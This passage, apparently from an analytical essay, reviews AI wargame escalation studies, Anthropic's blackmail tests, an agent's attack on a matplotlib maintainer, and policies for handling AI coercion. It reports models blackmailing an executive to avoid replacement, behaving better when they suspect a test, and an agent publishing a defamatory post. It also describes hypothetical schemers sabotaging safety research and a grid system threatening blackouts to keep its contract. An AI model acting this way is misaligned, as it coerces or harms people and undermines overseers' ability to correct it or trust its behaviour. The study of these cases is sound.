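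The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which made 85% of the threats and often failed to act on them. Claude acted on its threats more reliably, but opponents de-escalated after only 29% of them. To know whether threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. If they did so 10% of the time, the threats worked fairly well, but if the rate was also 27%, the threats had no effect.

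No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of actions. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

The game's rules explain at least some of it. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decides the winner. Fighting wears down both armies but leaves the disputed territory whole, so, unlike in the bargaining model of war, there is no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting for it. A player that concedes gets nothing in return. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lose them allies or encourage other challengers, and in one, that defeat would end their nation's independence.

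### Restraint and displays of force in the same games

GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines and lost all four that it played against other models, despite having greater nuclear strength. Its opponents noticed that it rarely carried out its threats. Claude described it as a systematic bluffer and kept taking territory.

Restraint seemed to have the opposite effect in the survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues, where a record of it made people less willing to resist, but that was a different kind of restraint. China had kept a deal, which lowers the harm a target expects if it complies. GPT-5.2 had announced consequences and then not imposed them, which lowers the harm a target expects if it refuses, so its opponents had reason to think that defying it was safe. A grid system could therefore lose leverage if it kept hinting at blackouts but never caused one, and gain leverage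 if it left people alone after each concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its other games, and won six of the eight deadline games. In one game it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Gemini, which had come to discount GPT-5.2's warnings, had predicted a conventional attack.

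If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would favour deadline games this strongly only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different storylines, including an expected first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of deadlines and storylines. The result fits the earlier reasoning that a system about to lose its position has less to lose by taking risks. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

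Some of the available actions resemble displays of withheld force, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were being considered, moving them forward, or setting one off where it would hurt nobody. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those scoring 450 or more, most of which involved using the weapons. (A separate count gives 4 of 28, or 14%.) The rate after milder actions must therefore have been slightly above 25%. This is weak evidence that displays work better than use, because models chose the milder actions in calmer moments, when opponents may have been readier to de-escalate anyway.

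The scoring also made force that a player showed but withheld worth less than force it had begun to use. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities won no more territory than a threat against the opponent's forces. Payne included this rule so that a strategic threat would carry full weight only after someone had shown a willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Claude's most escalatory actions are the study's closest example of coercion by restraint. In its 14 games, Claude threatened to destroy cities ten times and never went further. It explained that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". These threats used withheld force as leverage, but unlike the grid report, they came with an open demand for surrender, and in almost every case at least one side had already used smaller nuclear weapons.

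### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, a rule meant to imitate accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises both the rule and Payne's interpretation of it. Some of Payne's notes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war, but the main text corrects this.

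The rest of the escalation has several possible explanations. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts on which developers train models. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and has much less on how to accept defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials usually express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the threats but not the doubts.

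Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide evidence about models and very little about people. Such games can still be used to study how an AI system might behave. But the targets in Payne's games were also models, so the 27% of threats followed by de-escalation can't be used to predict how a grid operator's board would respond to a threat.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goals in the game may matter more than the models' training. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The countries tested or displayed nuclear weapons but avoided war. When they gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the displays. Finally, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its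 own terms, and this led to nuclear use.

They ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's players, theirs also had no menu of actions. They say they don't know which of the two changes mattered, and propose a few hundred runs of a single model and scenario to find out. An older experiment suggests such details can matter a great deal. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to play every country in a 14-day crisis, and found that users could control its tendency to escalate by changing its instructions or the randomness of its output.

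If assigned goals cause the escalation, overseers would at least know to look for the problem in those goals. This would only partly reassure them, because companies assign goals to AI agents all the time. A grid system instructed to protect its operator's market share, for example, would have a goal that others could obstruct.

### Pressure over Greenland

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a conflict over American attempts to acquire Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave or weaken an alliance. The other four included offering a deal, appealing to an institution and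 conceding.

With neutral instructions, 10.7% of the players' actions in the English-language games were escalations. The share was 28.6% when the instructions raised the prospect of American coercion, and 10.9% when they stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. All eight models escalated more under the coercion framing. The study's escalation index rose by 0.183 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, but by only 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7.

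These percentages combine all six players, so a Danish military build-up in response to American pressure counts the same as an American threat. They show that the prospect of coercion made the whole dispute more hostile, but not that it made the targets give in. The United States obtained concessions without any pressure in only 1.9% of the games that Adl and Williams considered clean, mostly in games with DeepSeek V3.2. The coercion framing halved the chance of such a peaceful outcome.

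The data are seriously flawed because 1,160 of the 3,615 game files appear to come from a mock program that stood in for the real models, and another 270 are uncertain. Every Danish and Chinese game is in one of these two groups, so Adl and Williams base their main conclusions on the English games. But 317 of the 2,572 English games also look like mock runs, and 70 are uncertain. The main analysis seems to include these games, because it used 77,137 actions and all 2,572 English games, at 30 actions each, would contain 77,160. Adl and Williams attribute the missing 23 to faulty rounds.

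The doubtful games probably can't explain the whole effect. If they are spread evenly over the different instructions, they make up 15% of each group. In the worst case, every doubtful action under the coercion framing was an escalation and none was under neutral instructions. The escalation rate in the remaining games would then rise from about 12.6% under neutral instructions to 16% under the coercion framing, which is less than half the reported increase.

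The models cooperated 87% of the time under neutral instructions, whereas the study's theory had predicted that a strong country would apply pressure and a weaker one would accept it unless outsiders intervened. Telling the models to treat Russia as a spoiler reduced escalation from 22.2% to 16.1%, although Adl and Williams had expected an increase. Neither result fits the idea that language models make threats regardless of circumstances.

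The study does not test displayed restraint. Its "military posture" action covers signalling, building up forces and making threats, so a model that showed its strength without using it would have chosen the same action as one that issued an ultimatum.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Models played countries in the nuclear and Greenland games. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests of 2025 are closer to the grid case, because the model acted as an AI system and its target was someone who could shut it down. The model worked for a fictional company and learned from the company's email that an executive intended to replace it and was having an affair.

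Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The Jerusalem Post reports that such behaviour was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between the goals it had been given.

In a typical message, the model told the executive that it would reveal the affair if the shutdown went ahead and keep it secret if the executive called the shutdown off. This is an explicit conditional threat with a coercive assurance. The assurance is weak because the model would still know the secret and could use it again. A message like the grid report would have mentioned the affair but not the shutdown. The blackmail rate doesn't measure how often a model would have sent such a message.

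Critics object that the tests were contrived, which Anthropic acknowledged. The emails placed a secret, a threat of replacement and a deadline close together, and gave the model few other ways to protect itself. A model trained on many stories might produce blackmail because it fits the plot. The executive was fictional, so the tests measured how often models attempted blackmail, not whether it would have worked.

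The 96% figure is also from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models that produced it, so it is not a rate for the systems of late 2026. The 2026 studies do not provide an updated rate, because they measured threats against rival countries by models playing presidents, not threats against the models' own overseers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest escalation rate of the eight models in the Greenland games, at 8.4% in the English sample, but those games did not put its own future at risk.

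### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model committed blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being evaluated.

Any overall blackmail rate would then depend heavily on how often a model recognises the test. With these two rates, a model that judged half its runs to be tests would commit blackmail in about 31% of all runs. If it judged 90% to be tests, the rate would fall to about 11%, even though it would be just as willing to blackmail someone when it believed the situation was real. A newer model could therefore score better because it is less willing to blackmail or because it recognises the test more often, and the score alone would not show which.

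The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion prevents blackmail. The runs that seemed more realistic to the model might have differed in other ways, or a model already leaning towards blackmail might have been more likely to call the situation real. Other tests provide better evidence of a causal link. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the less aware models were of being evaluated, the more often they misbehaved in secret.

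This supports the earlier point that a clean record means little if a system can tell when someone is checking. But some tests may make models look more dangerous than they are. A model asked to lead "State Alpha" against "State Beta" is unlikely to treat the crisis as real, and it may use nuclear weapons more freely for that reason, as people do in board games. Test awareness could therefore make the measured rate of blackmail lower, and the rate of nuclear use higher, than they would be in real situations.

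### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Real incidents avoid the problem of test awareness, though investigators have to work out what happened. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh described the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the program faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires any new code to have a human who can show that they understand it. According to Willison, the maintainers had labelled the task as suitable for newcomers.

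The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. It had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information, and it used what it found to argue that the rejection came from prejudice and insecurity. The post also presented invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

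Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code. The agent did push for a change, arguing that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. But the passages Shambaugh quotes contain no threat to publish more if the code stayed out and no offer to remove the post if it went in. Because the agent did the harm first and attached no condition to it, the post is retaliation or public pressure under the definitions used here, not a coercive threat, and it is nearly the opposite of displayed restraint.

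The post could still influence people other than its target. Another maintainer who had read about the case might accept an agent's code to avoid similar treatment. This would be fearful deference unless the agent or its operator had published the post partly as a warning to others. The attack did not get the code accepted, though Shambaugh thinks a similar one would work against "the right person".

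The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model operate a computer on its own. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator usually answered its questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported complaints about its conduct, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication, but left the agent running for six more days.

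The agent's personality file, which the operator published, probably contributed. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down or let people intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained no instruction to do harm and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent was free to edit the file, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

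Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75%, because it worked for 59 hours without a break and researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, because nobody can verify an anonymous account and the personality file could be invented. He gives a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These estimates come from one person, who was the target of the attack, but the published evidence supports treating the agent's independence as likely but unproven.

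Even if the agent did act alone, the incident is weak evidence about any particular model. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing, and nobody has established which model wrote the post.

Shambaugh could reject the agent's code, but only the operator could switch the agent off, and at first nobody knew who the operator was. An agent risks much less by antagonising a stranger than by antagonising its own operator. By the earlier reasoning about when a display is worth the risk, AI agents may therefore openly pressure outsiders first.

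## Proposals for how institutions should respond

An institution that thinks an AI system is using the harm it could do as leverage can refuse to give in, offer the system a better bargain, reduce that harm, or threaten the system in return. Nobody has tried any of these responses on a system that was actually coercing an institution, so the case for each rests mostly on game theory. The responses affect one another. For example, a better bargain can give the system something to lose, which makes it easier to deter than a system that expects to be replaced whatever it does.

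### Refusing to give in

The main reason to refuse is to deter future threats. Renewing the contract may harm the grid operator less than a blackout would, but it also shows this system, its successors and other companies' systems that a frightening report can win a contract. If these systems expected the operator never to give in, they would have no reason to send such a report. But an operator that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever a system makes a threat anyway, whether from stubbornness or by mistake.

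Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed a compromise in a work of fiction. The online essays *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and *Probabilistic Negotiation* explain it. Both start from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case neither gets anything.

Suppose a fair split is 5 each and the proposer demands 7. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7, or about 71%. The proposer then gets slightly less than 7 × 5/7 = 5 on average, and would have done better to ask for 5. The responder gets about 2.1 on average, but would get nothing by refusing outright. If the proposer demands 9, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

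A similar rule works for threats. If a system would gain G from a concession and lose L by carrying out its threat, it can expect a net loss from threatening as long as the target concedes with a probability below L/(G + L). The table applies this rule to the grid operator, which loses 30 by conceding. The first two rows use figures from earlier sections, where the operator loses 100 in a blackout. The last two replace the blackout with a catastrophe in which it loses 10,000.

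| Case | System's gain from a concession | System's loss from carrying out the threat | Limit on conceding | Operator's average loss if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure system, blackout | 10 | 100 | 91% | 36 |
| System with a 90% chance of replacement, blackout | 90 | 10 | 10% | 93 |
| Secure system, catastrophe | 10 | 100 | 91% | 936 |
| Catastrophe that hurts the system equally | 10 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 40 |

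Against a secure system, the operator loses an average of 36 per threat under this policy, only slightly more than the 30 it would lose by always conceding, so the policy is worthwhile if it prevents about a sixth of threats. But a system that is about to lose its position has little to lose by carrying out its threat, so the operator has to refuse nine times out of ten and will usually suffer the blackout if the system isn't bluffing.

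The policy does much worse in the third row, where a single threat harms the operator as much as 31 concessions, so the policy would have to prevent about 97% of threats to be worthwhile. If a catastrophe destroyed the operator, there would also be no later threats to deter. The fourth row is less alarming because a tiny chance of refusal is enough to deter a system that would be harmed equally. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* has a similar example, in which two drivers drive straight at each other and each would lose 100 in a crash. If one driver swerves only 97% of the time, the other no longer gains by refusing to swerve. But an AI system with copies elsewhere might lose very little in a disaster that ruined a region.

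An operator facing a catastrophic threat could instead concede something less valuable to the system. If the operator grants only a short extension, worth 1 to the system instead of 10, and uses it to remove the system's access, it can concede with a probability of up to 99% without making threats worthwhile.

All these limits require the operator to know what the system stands to gain and lose. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises people to refuse if they know nothing about the other side's payoffs, but that advice is hard to follow if the harm could be catastrophic. The policy also does nothing to discourage a party that would carry out the harm for its own reasons. As one commenter on the essay points out, a lender that says it will repossess your house is not bluffing and doesn't lose by following through.

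A system could also exploit the policy by bargaining in stages. Another commenter describes a proposer who demands 9 and, if refused, offers a fair split. If the responder accepts the first demand half the time and always accepts the second offer, the proposer averages 7. To prevent this, the responder can announce that it will always reject a first demand from anyone who makes second offers.

Random refusal may be hardest for a public body. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried the idea at work, telling a manager that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying at the company. The author received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager never saw the roll. A regulator deciding whether to risk a city's electricity would have to let the AI system verify the roll and would have to defend it to the city's residents.

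### When both sides commit

The main objection to refusal is that, although an operator can make threats pointless by committing never to concede, the system can make refusal pointless by committing to always carry out its threats. Whichever side commits first, and makes sure the other knows it, has the advantage.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how bargaining between two AI agents, Alice and Bob, can end in conflict. The agents may be able to make commitments that people can't. Before they bargain, each can commit to a procedure for making demands. If Alice has committed to accept no less than 50% of a resource and Bob has committed to demand 70%, no split satisfies both. Each then does what it had planned to do if talks failed, which may be to fight.

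This can happen even though the model leaves out bluffing and private information. One reason is that an agent doesn't always know what the other has committed to, and may prefer not to know. Alice might make sure she can't learn of Bob's commitment so that he gains nothing by making it, but Bob might be doing the same. They can reduce the danger with conditional commitments, such as agreeing to renegotiate if their demands turn out to be incompatible.

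The model suggests that a rule against concessions is most useful if the institution publishes it before deploying the system. If the institution waits until the week of the contract decision, the system might already have set its switching commands to run automatically. The model doesn't include reputations or the choices of human developers, both of which would matter to a grid operator.

### Trading with AI systems

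Refusal removes the reward for threats but gives an AI system no better way to achieve its goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should provide one. AI systems are currently their developers' property. A developer has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the developer's, and a capable system with such goals has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs.

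| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Here "attack" means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

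Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They don't expect a contract that forbids attacks to hold, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. They hope instead for billions of small exchanges, such as people providing computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. An attack would end this trade. If trade added 200 a year to each side's payoff from peace, then after ten years that payoff would equal the payoff from a successful attack, and after that it would be higher. In this illustration, however, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so the two sides also need some reason to trust each other.

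They think a right not to be shut down would work less well than contract rights. Humans would lose what the AI gains from such a right, so the AI would have little reason to believe that they would keep respecting it. People would have a reason to respect contract rights because they would profit from the trade. In the grid case, a system with contract rights could sell its network models to its successor's developer, and so might gain from being replaced.

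Goldstein also suggests offering AI systems citizenship, or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies almost never go to war with one another. The evidence for this pattern comes entirely from human democracies.

### How long trade can keep the peace

The main objection to trade is that it protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even after AI surpassed people at every task, but their argument excludes systems powerful enough to need nothing from humans. Mohseni replies that trade keeps the peace only while it is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trading with people disappear as the AI stops depending on them.

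People could do badly even before then, according to one of Mohseni's theorems. It assumes that the AI doesn't care about human welfare at all, and that it would rather give people enough to keep their labour and institutions going than produce everything alone. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, human welfare approaches whichever is higher: what people would have if bargaining failed, or what the AI must give them to keep them working. (Bargaining power here means advantages such as patience and speed.)

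Suppose human welfare was 100 before AI, would be 60 if bargaining failed, and must be at least 40 for people to keep working. The theorem implies that people end up with 60, which is worse than before AI, even though the AI still needs them and nobody has broken an agreement.

Mohseni also shows why the timing of commitments matters. In a two-period model, humans can halt the development of more capable AI after the first period. Suppose halting would give humans 50 and the AI 20, while continuing would produce 200, of which the AI would be strong enough to keep 160. Humans would get only 40 by continuing, so they halt. Both sides would do better if development continued and humans got 60, but humans can't trust the AI to hand over that much later. If the AI could bind itself in the first period, humans would halt only when no later split was better for both sides. Mohseni therefore recommends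 that, while people can still halt development, they build devices that commit AI systems to future terms, because the terms will be worse for people if they wait. Nobody knows how to build a device that would bind a system much more capable than its designers.

### Deals with early misaligned systems

Narrower deals wouldn't need new legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying schemers that are too weak to take over but could help make later systems safer. Schemers are AI systems that strategically hide aims their developers would not want.

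An early schemer can reach an agreement with people now, and its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research is considering systems with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable models will soon replace such a system, and they may not share its goals. It could secretly help a successor in the hope of a reward, but it can't reach an agreement with a successor that doesn't exist yet.

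Under the proposed deal, the system would reveal its misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the system's interests, and the system and the trustees would decide how to spend it. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had complied. The delay would also give the system a stake in humans remaining in control.

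Redwood Research regards the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle to making deals with AI. Developers often deceive models in tests, so a model might reasonably think an offer is a trick to make it confess. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a proposal that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. Even a genuine deal could be bad for the model, because a developer that learns its aims may retrain it.

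Transformer also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objections to Fish. The result shows that a model can respond to an offer, but it doesn't show that payment would restrain a capable model that was scheming.

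### A deal or a payment for restraint

Redwood Research includes "Not try to take over the lab" among the things a developer might pay an AI for, which sounds like protection money. By the baseline test from the first section, a system that demands payment for not sabotaging the grid is making a threat, even if the payment is called a deal.

A deal is different if it reduces the system's leverage. The grid operator could pay for a complete list of the system's routes to the switching commands and then close them, which would leave the system with nothing to threaten with. Paying every year for the system not to use those routes would let it keep its leverage and raise the price.

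Even a deal that removes leverage can reward the wrong behaviour. Transformer warns that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might learn to scheme and save the evidence to collect the payment. Redwood Research leans towards paying only systems that are scheming. This makes sense if the developer is paying to stop sabotage, but a well-behaved system would then earn nothing for an equally useful report. Overseers could avoid this by paying the same modest reward to any system that discloses a flaw, provided they can check that the system didn't create it.

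Trade also requires abilities that a coercer could use. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. A system that can prove it will honour a contract can perhaps also prove it will carry out a threat, and one that can identify what an operator values can use that to choose its threats. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than one-sided ones do. They also hope that improvements in coercive skill will largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train. This is less reassuring if AI systems improve and the institutions facing them do not.

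### Reducing the system's leverage

An operator that could easily get through a blackout would have less need to work out what the grid report meant. In an earlier example, refusing raised the chance of a blackout from 10% to 60%, so the operator did better to comply, at a loss of 30. If an independent backup reduced the loss in a blackout from 100 to below 60, refusing would add less than 30 to the expected loss, and the operator would do better to refuse even though the threat would be just as believable as before.

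Making the system replaceable has a similar effect. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without an agreement. The same logic should apply with the roles reversed, so if three systems can run the grid equally well, none of them should be able to demand much for staying. But Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so the alternatives should come from different developers. Goldstein also recommends a wide range of AI designs, because systems that think very differently may find it harder to act together.

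Institutions can also adopt a standing rule to repair every weakness that a system discloses, whatever its motive seems to be. The engineers would then close the grid system's access on the day they received the report. This would remove the basis for any threat and also serve the purpose of an honest report. The engineers could do this without accusing the system of anything, so the rule should discourage honest reports less than a policy of shutting down every system that files one.

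The main objection to this policy is that reserves cost money. A backup that sits idle for years is an obvious target for budget cuts, and engineers who never run the grid by hand will forget how. Reducing a system's leverage can also be dangerous, because a system that detects the change has a reason to use its leverage before losing it. An operator would therefore do better to build the backup before giving the system access to the switching commands.

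Goldstein proposes measures on a larger scale. Some could help humans and AI systems agree about who would win a conflict: better tests of the relevant capabilities, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games involving AI. Limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and on the use of AI to improve AI, would reduce the power shifts that make today's bargains unreliable. Even just slowing those shifts could help. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps are more dangerous.

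Capping capabilities can make them harder to measure, because capable systems may hide their strength to avoid being halted. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Goldstein recognises that a cap would be hard to negotiate with AI systems, because any compromise that allowed some self-improvement would also allow some shift in power. A cap in one country also does little if developers elsewhere ignore it.

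### Deterring an AI system

Overseers could also threaten the system. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a "price list" of penalties in advance. For instance, AI systems might lose a particular cluster of computers if they attacked a particular city. This would give both sides a clear limit in a conflict that might otherwise have none.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful AI outside human control. An adversary can be deterred only if it notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have the incentives this requires. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

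However, a system that is bargaining must respond to incentives in some way. A coercer holds back harm if it gets what it wants, so its actions depend on what others do. It must also prefer some outcomes to others, or it would have no reason to make a demand. This argument doesn't require any view about machine minds. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that, for deals, it is enough that AIs "act like they're able to make deals", and the same could be said of deterrence.

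This reply is sound, but it shows only that some incentive would work, and overseers may not have one that is large enough. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system that expects shutdown has little to fear from further punishment. The grid system with a 90% chance of replacement, for example, had only 10 left to lose. If the operator had set aside a fund for the system's chosen causes, worth 60 to the system and payable only after a peaceful handover, the system would have had 70 to lose.

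Deterrence therefore works better on a system that owns something, and Salib and Goldstein regard contract and property rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AI. The operator must also assure the system that it will keep its property if it behaves, because the threat of confiscation gives no reason to avoid sabotage if the system would lose its funds anyway.

These policies would not help against a system that wanted nothing overseers could give or take away. For that case, Generous and colleagues recommend studying dangerous AI on computers isolated from outside networks, and preparing teams and resources before a system escapes control. They also want more secrecy about methods for detecting malicious AI, because developers now train models on public discussions of them. Secrecy would conflict with some of the other policies, since a system cannot respond to a price list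 or a rule against concessions unless it knows about it.
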